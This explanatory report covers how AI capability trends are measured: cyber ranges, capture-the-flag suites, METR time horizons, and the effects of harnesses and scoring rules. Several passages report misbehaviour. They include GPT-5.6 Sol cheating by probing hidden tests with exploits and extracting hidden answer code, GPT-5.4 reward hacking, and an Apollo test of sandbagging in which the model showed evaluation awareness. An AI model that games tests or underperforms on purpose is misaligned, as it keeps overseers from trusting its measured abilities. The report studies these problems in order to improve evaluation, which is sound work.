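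### Results on "The Last Ones"

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to solve the range. It completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

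| Model | Complete attacks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million |

Two of the rows have the same model name. AISI points out that a later iteration of a model can change the estimate of what leading models can do, even without a new release. Anyone comparing a future model with "Claude Mythos Preview" therefore has to specify the checkpoint.

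The completion criterion is very sensitive to small changes in reliability. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with the same probability $s$ and a single failure ends the run. It completes the attack with probability $s^{32}$, so a 30% completion rate requires $s\approx 0.963$ and a 60% rate requires $s\approx 0.984$. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the completion rate. The real steps aren't equally hard, since equal difficulty would give an average of 18 steps at a 30% completion rate and Mythos Preview averaged 22. But for any long chain of steps, the completion rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Average steps rise more evenly, which makes them the better measure of progress between rounds, although completion is closer to what an attacker wants.

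Neither measure is much evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended company. The range has no human defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access.

### How much of the difference chance could explain

Keeping the test the same doesn't keep luck the same. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the first, six against three, but a difference of that size is common between equally good models. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded. If someone dealt those nine successes at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more in 37% of cases:

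$$p=\frac{2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{62{,}120}{167{,}960}\approx 0.37$$

Here $k$ is the number of successes in the first group. The result is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and statisticians usually want it below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

The newer checkpoint is probably better than the first, because it completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the first could not complete it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems. In the table, Opus 4.6 had no completions in ten attempts and the newer checkpoint had six, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, whereas zero completions against three gives 0.21. The completions in the table alone therefore show progress from the first row to the last, but they don't establish any of the smaller differences between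 neighbouring rows.

An evaluator would need a little over forty runs of each model to tell a true 30% completion rate from a true 60% rate with 80% reliability. At 100 million tokens a run, that is more than four billion tokens per model. Ten runs could also lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that a model can't complete the attack, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten about 6% of the time.

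### Rounds run at different token budgets

Every row in the table has the same token budget, and the comparison depends on this. The tenfold budget increase that OpenAI cites improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, while Mythos Preview's 22 steps are only 38% more than Opus 4.6's 16. Changing the budget can therefore affect results more than moving from one leading model to the next.

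Suppose an evaluator tests a model in spring with a budget of 10 million tokens, and it completes an average of ten steps. In autumn she gives its successor the same test with 100 million tokens, and it averages sixteen. If the first model was one of those that gain 59% from the larger budget, it would also have averaged about sixteen with 100 million tokens. The larger budget may therefore explain the whole increase, with no change in capability.

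She can't fix this afterwards by subtracting 59%, because "up to" means that 59% was the largest gain. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. If an old model averages eight steps at 10 million tokens and nine at 100 million, while a new one averages ten and sixteen, the new model is ahead by two steps at the smaller budget and seven at the larger one. Both comparisons are fair, but they imply very different rates of improvement.

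AISI deals with this by plotting the steps a model has completed against the tokens it has used, so that readers can compare models at any token count. This helps most with older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had ten runs each, of up to 10 million tokens, so their results don't show what they would have done with more. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their curves are less certain beyond 10 million. Reading a curve at 10 million tokens also assumes that a model starts the attack the same way whether its token limit is high or low. If a model has access to its limit, a higher one might lead it to explore more at first.

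Evaluators can also compare the cost per success, which OpenAI recommends reporting where success can be measured over repeated attempts. If three of ten runs succeed and each run uses at most 100 million tokens, the total averages at most 333 million tokens per complete attack. With six successes, the average is at most 167 million. An attacker with money to spend may care more about cost per success than about the completion rate, and evaluators can compare it more easily across budgets.

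AISI gives every model a simple harness and a very low budget of 2.5 million tokens per task on its larger collection of short tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. AISI says that this setup understates what models can do, and that it accepts this to keep the results comparable over time. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then uses each model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, in this case the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

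The 2.5-million-token cap is suitable for tracking a trend across models, but results under it would be a poor basis for ruling out a capability. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. It failed at least one attempt at the sixth, but solved it every time when AISI removed the cap.

### Google's twelve hard challenges

Google also kept a set of cyber tests unchanged for several models, but used a far more lenient criterion for success. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company and an outside partner wrote fifty challenges and rated twelve of them hard. Each tests a single skill that an attacker would need, such as researching a target or staying hidden. The challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must obtain a hidden piece of text. Google gives the model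 between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the twelve hard challenges. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's score would be nine without the two challenges it solved using an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved both in the intended way.

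Because Google used the same challenges, a reader can compare the models challenge by challenge. If Gemini 3 Pro solved the six that the 2.5 models had solved and five more, all five differences favour it. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen, or about 6%. That would be fairly good evidence for such a small test, and better than the comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints.

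A bigger worry is the number of attempts, which Google varies with the model and the difficulty of the challenge. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at each of the twelve challenges has a 10% chance of solving any given one in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in 200. It would solve about one of the twelve with ten attempts at each, and about ten with 200. Google may well have given the 2.5 models and Gemini 3 Pro similar numbers of attempts, in which case the increase from six to eleven is real. Developers who want such scores to be comparable should print the number of attempts next to each.

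Google concluded that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were below its capability threshold for cyber, although Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard challenges. Google calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level, and a model reaches it in cyber if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google also has an alert threshold, which warns that a model may soon reach the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold when Google concluded that it was below the capability threshold.

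Google had expected the fifty challenges to become too easy, so it and its partner wrote thirteen harder ones, each simulating a whole attack in several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the thirteen from end to end, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the threshold. The old challenges had shown a steep rise but couldn't settle that question, so Google was probably right to look at a more realistic test before deciding. But a score of zero doesn't show whether the model improved on its predecessors, since every weaker model would presumably score zero too.

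Google dropped other tests in the same period. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists, alongside the fifty challenges, an earlier Google suite of 13 in-house capture-the-flag exercises, 13 from the training platform Hack The Box and three vulnerability-detection tests. By the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had retired all the cyber evaluations in its previous model cards except the fifty challenges, because the others added little information. Retiring them seems a reasonable way to save testers' time, but it ended any trend those tests had begun to show.

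Google's verdict changed with Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi quotes the summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), in which Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber threshold, meaning the model without the safeguards Google has added. This is weaker than the category Google had defined for Gemini 3 Pro, which covers models that it cannot rule out being *at* the threshold, because a model can approach a threshold without being at it. The twelve hard challenges could hardly explain the change of verdict by themselves. Gemini 3 Pro had left only one unsolved, so even a much stronger successor could solve at most one more.

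### How an unchanged test changes its meaning

A saturated test can't measure further progress. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. AISI's short tasks are nearly saturated too. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in every attempt, even with the low cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The estimates for the newest models also depend heavily on those six tasks, for which AISI has only a few timings from human experts. If the six tasks take people half as long as AISI assumes, AISI has overestimated the newest models' horizons but hardly overestimated those of older models, so its estimated trend is too steep.

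With a result of six out of ten, "The Last Ones" still has some room to measure improvement. But AISI expects that undefended ranges will soon stop distinguishing the best models from each other, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends adding active defenders. Its own results suggest that capture-the-flag exercises are approaching saturation, but for ranges it relies on AISI's assessment. Evaluators would learn more about real companies from a defended range, but they would have to start a new series of results.

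Leaked tasks have the opposite effect, because scores keep rising even though the capability may not be. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark built on real systems such as mobile phones and databases, says that cyber tests that models haven't yet saturated often depend on documented vulnerabilities and public write-ups. The longer such a test stays in use, the more solutions appear online, and a newer model will usually have trained on more of them than an older one. Models with web search, which Google's harness provides, may also be able to look up solutions they didn't see in training.

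OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Classified tasks should leak less, but outsiders would have to take the government's word that the tasks had stayed the same.

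Evaluators who don't fully reset the target between models also give the later model an easier test, even if the task description is unchanged. RAND observed one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could raise or lower scores. A model might hold back to appear harmless, or try harder because it thinks the task is an exercise with no victims. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would hold back by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did not underperform on purpose, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive to underperform, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's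 written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In the matching samples without the incentive, the figure was 0%.

*GPT5.5 released*, an online discussion that quotes OpenAI's system card, shows that the 52% comes from the third task only, where the model had an incentive to score below 50%. The obvious bait in that task may explain much of the suspicion. The figure doesn't directly measure suspicion in cyber tests, although a network with no defenders and no consequences for setting off alarms might also look artificial to a model. The near-perfect scores are some reassurance that GPT-5.5's cyber results weren't deliberately low. The model's suspicion weakens that evidence, because a model that recognises a test for underperformance has a reason to do well on that test in particular.

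Later figures don't yet show a clear trend. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo can count only what a model writes down, so the newer model may suspect tests less often or may mention its suspicions less often. Zvi describes evaluation awareness as much higher for Gemini 4 Argon and finds mixed evidence on how much it affected the results.

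## Old models run again on changed tasks and software

Successive models given the same test may differ in how readily they recognise it, as well as in what they can do. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the same model on a changed test. Any difference between the model's two results must then come from the test or from chance. METR, a nonprofit, did this in January 2026, when it reran older models after changing both its tasks and its software.

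### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure that AISI also uses for its short cyber tasks. METR's main figure is the 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. When the model succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the human would.

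According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary mean does. Each model gets six attempts at each task. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. With natural logarithms, the curve is

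$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with $\ln h$ as the model's capability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long the task takes people. In principle, METR can therefore add new tasks without anchors, because a two-hour task has the same place on the scale in any suite. In practice, this works only as well as human time predicts how difficult tasks are for models.

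Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve reaches 0.8, which happens when $\beta(\ln h-\ln t)=\ln 4$. So

$$t_{80}=h\,e^{-\ln 4/\beta}=\frac{320}{4^{1/0.6}}\approx 32\text{ minutes}$$

The model succeeds half the time on tasks of more than five hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. On the same curve, its chance of completing a forty-hour task is 23%.

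Horizons at different success rates aren't independent evidence, because they are all calculated from the same two-parameter curve. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. For example, if such results raised the 50% horizon above from 320 to 400 minutes and flattened the slope to 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall from 32 minutes to 25, even though the model had done no worse on short tasks.

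With such a flat curve, a large change in a time horizon may also reflect a difference of only a few percentage points in success rate. At a slope of 0.6, raising a model's success rate at a given task length from 50% to 55% lengthens its horizon by 40%.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

The original version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), used 170 tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It generally revised or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. For 13 of the revised tasks, it changed only the estimated human time, which changed their position on the scale but not what models had to do.

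TH1 also had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. METR also switched from Vivaria, the evaluation software it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for the models that have both estimates in METR's comparison. The values are from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March.

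| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed. If their slopes are near 0.6, GPT-5's 55% rise corresponds to only six or seven percentage points of success on tasks near its horizon. The changes in horizon still affect comparisons between models. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the earlier one on TH1, but the two are nearly equal on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's on TH1, but only one and a half times as long on TH1.1.

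It's also easy to mix the versions by accident. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 on TH1 and 59 times on TH1.1. A reader who remembers the TH1 figure for GPT-4 1106 and looks up the TH1.1 figure for GPT-5 will calculate a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both versions.

The old models' estimates fell and the new models' rose, so the trend got steeper. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on TH1 and every 131 days on TH1.1. A doubling time of $T$ days means growth by a factor of $2^{365/T}$ a year, so yearly growth went from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which METR calls 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by about 26%. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 99-fold at the first rate and about 330-fold at the second.

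Most of the models in the update were already on the old chart, and they had not improved between the two measurements. But some readers took the update mainly as news about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary subtitled "Now 10x/Year", calls the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI.

METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new task suite and to random variation between runs, with the software contributing relatively little. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. The mismatch can be much larger in other kinds of work. The main author puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software and research,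 partly because models perceive images poorly. A much smaller mismatch among software tasks could produce the January changes. Weak models would look worse if the added short tasks were harder for models than old ones of the same length, and strong models would look better if the added long tasks were easier than the old ones.

How designers pick tasks could also affect the trend. The same author says that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. This approach might exclude long tasks that look hopeless for AI, even if people find them no harder than others of the same length. Later models would then appear to improve faster than they would on a random sample of long tasks.

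The new doubling time of 131 days falls just inside TH1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR explains that the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, so the two results should have been closer than the interval suggests. Some of the difference may be because METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

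METR thinks the improvements in the new suite justify a slight change in what it measures. That seems right for the faulty tasks. But fixing faults doesn't make 131 days the true rate for software work in general, because neither suite is a random sample of such work.

### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so the table above can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, METR ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The horizons are again in minutes.

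| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on the old tasks with the old software. Changing only the software lowered the score to 78 minutes (down 17%), and then changing the tasks raised it to 119 minutes (up 53%). METR's main table gives 121 minutes for the new tasks and software, a negligible difference. By these figures, the new tasks made o3 look much better, and the new software offset part of the gain.

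The estimated effect of each change depends on which is made first. Changing the tasks first raises o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, or by 23%, and the new software then adds only 3%. The new software therefore lowered o3's horizon by sixteen minutes on the old tasks but raised it by three on the new ones. Perhaps o3 responds to the software differently on the two sets of tasks, but random variation could also explain a discrepancy of this size.

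For GPT-4o, changing only the tasks or only the software reduced the horizon by about a third, and changing both reduced it by a little under half. There is no single correct way to divide the combined reduction between tasks and software. Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon hardly changed in any combination, so an evaluator who had checked only that model would have concluded that neither change mattered.

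METR also compared the software on the old tasks for two more models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 34%, from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. METR says that software accounts for little of the overall change. This fits the new suite better than the old one, where the software comparisons range from −35% to +34%, though some of that range is certainly noise.

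All these estimates have wide confidence intervals. The 95% interval for o3 on the old tasks runs from 49 to 171 minutes with Vivaria and from 39 to 150 with Inspect. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own groups of tasks, individual tasks and runs, fits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the horizon varies. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, which matters for estimating o3's horizon on software tasks in general but is mostly irrelevant to comparing two pieces of software on the same tasks.

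A paired test removes the variation in difficulty between tasks by comparing success rates task by task. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one, and new software reduces these rates to 85% and 5%. The two tasks are 80 points apart, so an average over a few randomly chosen tasks would be very uncertain. But the software lowered both rates by five points, and a paired test can easily detect this if the drop is similar across many tasks.

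In METR's paired tests, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant, even though its horizon had risen by a third, while o3's had fallen by less than half as much. This can happen because the paired test compares average success rates, whereas the horizon depends on a fitted curve that a few results on long tasks can shift considerably.

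METR also tested the software's effect on each task and found a significant difference on only three, no more than chance would produce across so many tasks. Models did better with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31. METR thinks this imbalance probably comes from GPT-4o and o3, and concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. The prompts can also influence how often a model cheats, according to METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

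Models can still have different harnesses after they are all moved to Inspect, the software that runs the evaluation. METR chooses each model's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around it, after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. The options METR names include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding tools. Choosing a harness for each model improves elicitation, but some of the difference between two models' scores may come from their harnesses.

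The long tasks added in TH1.1 made estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The improvement didn't last, because the next models solved the new tasks too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that people should take the organisation's warnings about noise literally. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, the main author thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

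### Models that METR didn't run again

METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models and made TH1.1 estimates for only 14. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, the software through which they use tools, so rerunning them would have added another harness difference. METR skipped others because they were far from the best when released and would hardly have affected the trend.

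Time may be a further obstacle for evaluators with many old models to run again. METR says a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. At that pace, re-evaluating 33 models one after another would take eight to fifteen months, although an evaluator could run several at once and would already know how to set up the older ones.

METR ran an early GPT-4 (the 32k version of 0314) and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. Their TH1.1 estimates combine the new tasks with the old software, because METR ran both models with Vivaria. If this is the GPT-4 version whose horizon fell by 35%, the change of software can't have caused any of that fall.

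Leaving out weak models makes sense for tracking the best ones, but it makes other comparisons harder. Grok 4, for example, has a TH1 horizon of 109 minutes but no TH1.1 horizon. The old figure can't be reliably converted, because the horizons of the 2025 models in the table rose by anywhere from 7% to 55%. Applying those increases to Grok 4 gives a TH1.1 horizon of 117 to 169 minutes, and the true value may lie outside that range. Finding it would require running Grok 4 on TH1.1.

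METR combined the two versions to keep a trend going back to 2019, using TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and TH1.1 estimates for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original, though a straight line fits the points slightly less well.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the three earliest points are identical in both trends. Where the stitched trend switches suites, it compares GPT-3.5 measured on TH1 with GPT-4 0314 measured on TH1.1. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 0314's horizon was about eleven times as long on TH1, but it is only about seven times as long on the stitched trend. Nobody knows how GPT-3.5 would have done on TH1.1. If its horizon had also fallen by a third, GPT-4 0314's would again be about eleven times as long.

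The main author argues that errors in the earliest models matter little for the long trend, for example whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, would span about 15 doublings in the first case and 13 in the second, so the doubling times would differ by about a sixth. METR fits the trend to many models, which makes the effect smaller. The argument is fairly convincing for the period since 2019, but it doesn't help with the trend since 2023, where the January update made the largest difference.

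### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, models had become too capable for TH1.1 as well, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR released its next update, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

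According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. It also selected tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with humans'.

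Timing people is harder on longer tasks. An evaluator who wants three successful human attempts at a forty-hour task must pay for at least three weeks of skilled work, and more if anyone fails. METR had already run into this problem with TH1.1, where it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. A colleague of the main author warned that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

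As with AISI's six longest cyber tasks, overestimating the human times would make the trend look too steep. If the tasks take people half as long as evaluators believe, a model that completes half of them is given a time horizon twice as long as it should be. If horizons double every few months, that error makes the model look several months more advanced than it is.

Human time also links the results from the old and new suites, since METR still expresses difficulty as the time people need. But January's update had already shown that a model's position on this scale can change when the tasks change. Running old models on the new tasks reveals such shifts only if those models have a reasonable chance of solving them. GPT-4 1106, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes and a slope of 0.6, would have about a 2% chance on a forty-hour task. METR could learn almost nothing from its failures about whether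 the new tasks were easier or harder than old ones of the same length. Models strong enough to solve some of the longest tasks and weak enough to fail some of the short ones are much more useful for linking the two suites.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites two figures from the update, as reported by the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

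It's not obvious whether a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is faster or slower than before. Newsroom America reports that horizons doubled every four months on the original plot, which would make the new figure a slight acceleration. But METR's figure for the original dataset was about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. In January's TH1.1 results, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the new figure falls between the two. Judging whether progress has sped up requires the old and new trends for the same models over the same period.

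Open-ended tasks are also harder to score, because people have to decide whether a proposed evaluation is any good, whereas a program can check whether code works. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Both accounts can be right if "useful" is a higher standard than "borderline above the bar", but a developer could cite whichever one gave the verdict it wanted.

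The reported improvement since last year also depends on the scorers. Researchers who have read many designs by AI models may become stricter, or may get used to the designs' weaknesses. METR could check for this by having its staff score designs from old and new models in random order, without telling them which model wrote which. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

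A longer horizon on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, where tasks are easier and success is easier to verify. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret this gap. It may exist because developers train models heavily on problems with automatic scoring. The real tasks may also be harder, which would produce a gap even if the type of scoring made no difference.

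### One model and one test with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra shows the effect of a harness more clearly, because the model and the test stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

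The harness therefore made a difference of 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, 33 points below Astra's standard score of 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as the figure to use for comparisons with other models. Comparing Opus 5's 30% with Astra's 99.9% would show a gain of 70 points, more than half of which came from the harness. To compare the two models at their best, an evaluator would also have to run Opus 5 with whatever context-management features suit it.

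## The same test runs scored under different rules

A harness affects what a model does during a test. After the test, evaluators can still change the result without rerunning anything, because they choose how to score the runs and combine the scores into one figure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, these choices alone moved the model's 50% time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

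### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran Sol on the TH1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

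METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon with those runs excluded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about twenty months of progress if horizons double every 131 days, as in METR's January results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

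Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task six times, with two proper solutions, one failure and three good scores won by cheating. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops the three cheating runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. The first rule assumes that without cheating the model would have failed all three runs, the second that it would have done as well as in its honest attempts, and the third that it would have solved them all. Dropping the runs can overstate the model's ability. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well.

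Dropping runs also removes evidence. If a model cheats in all six attempts at a task, there is nothing left to score, and METR ended up with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks matter most for a model like Sol because it solves nearly all the short ones whatever its horizon is. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would solve 93% of ten-minute tasks and one with a 71-hour horizon would solve 97%, a difference that is easy to miss. On sixteen-hour tasks, the rates would be 45% and 71%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or more. Losing even two or three of them leaves the upper end of the estimate almost unconstrained, and METR's interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

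METR had a milder version of the same problem with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the model's horizon would have been roughly 13 hours if all the successes from the first pass had counted. Human reviewers then found that some of them came from reward hacking, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was either slightly ahead of it or far behind, depending on whether those successes counted. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on those decisions.

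### Whether cheating should count as failure

A time horizon is meant to show how much work a model can do. A model that copies the expected answer out of hidden code has not done the work, and most real jobs don't come with a hidden answer to copy. Counting the copy as a success would also make the score depend on how many bugs the test has. If METR fixed the bugs before the next round, the same model would appear less capable.

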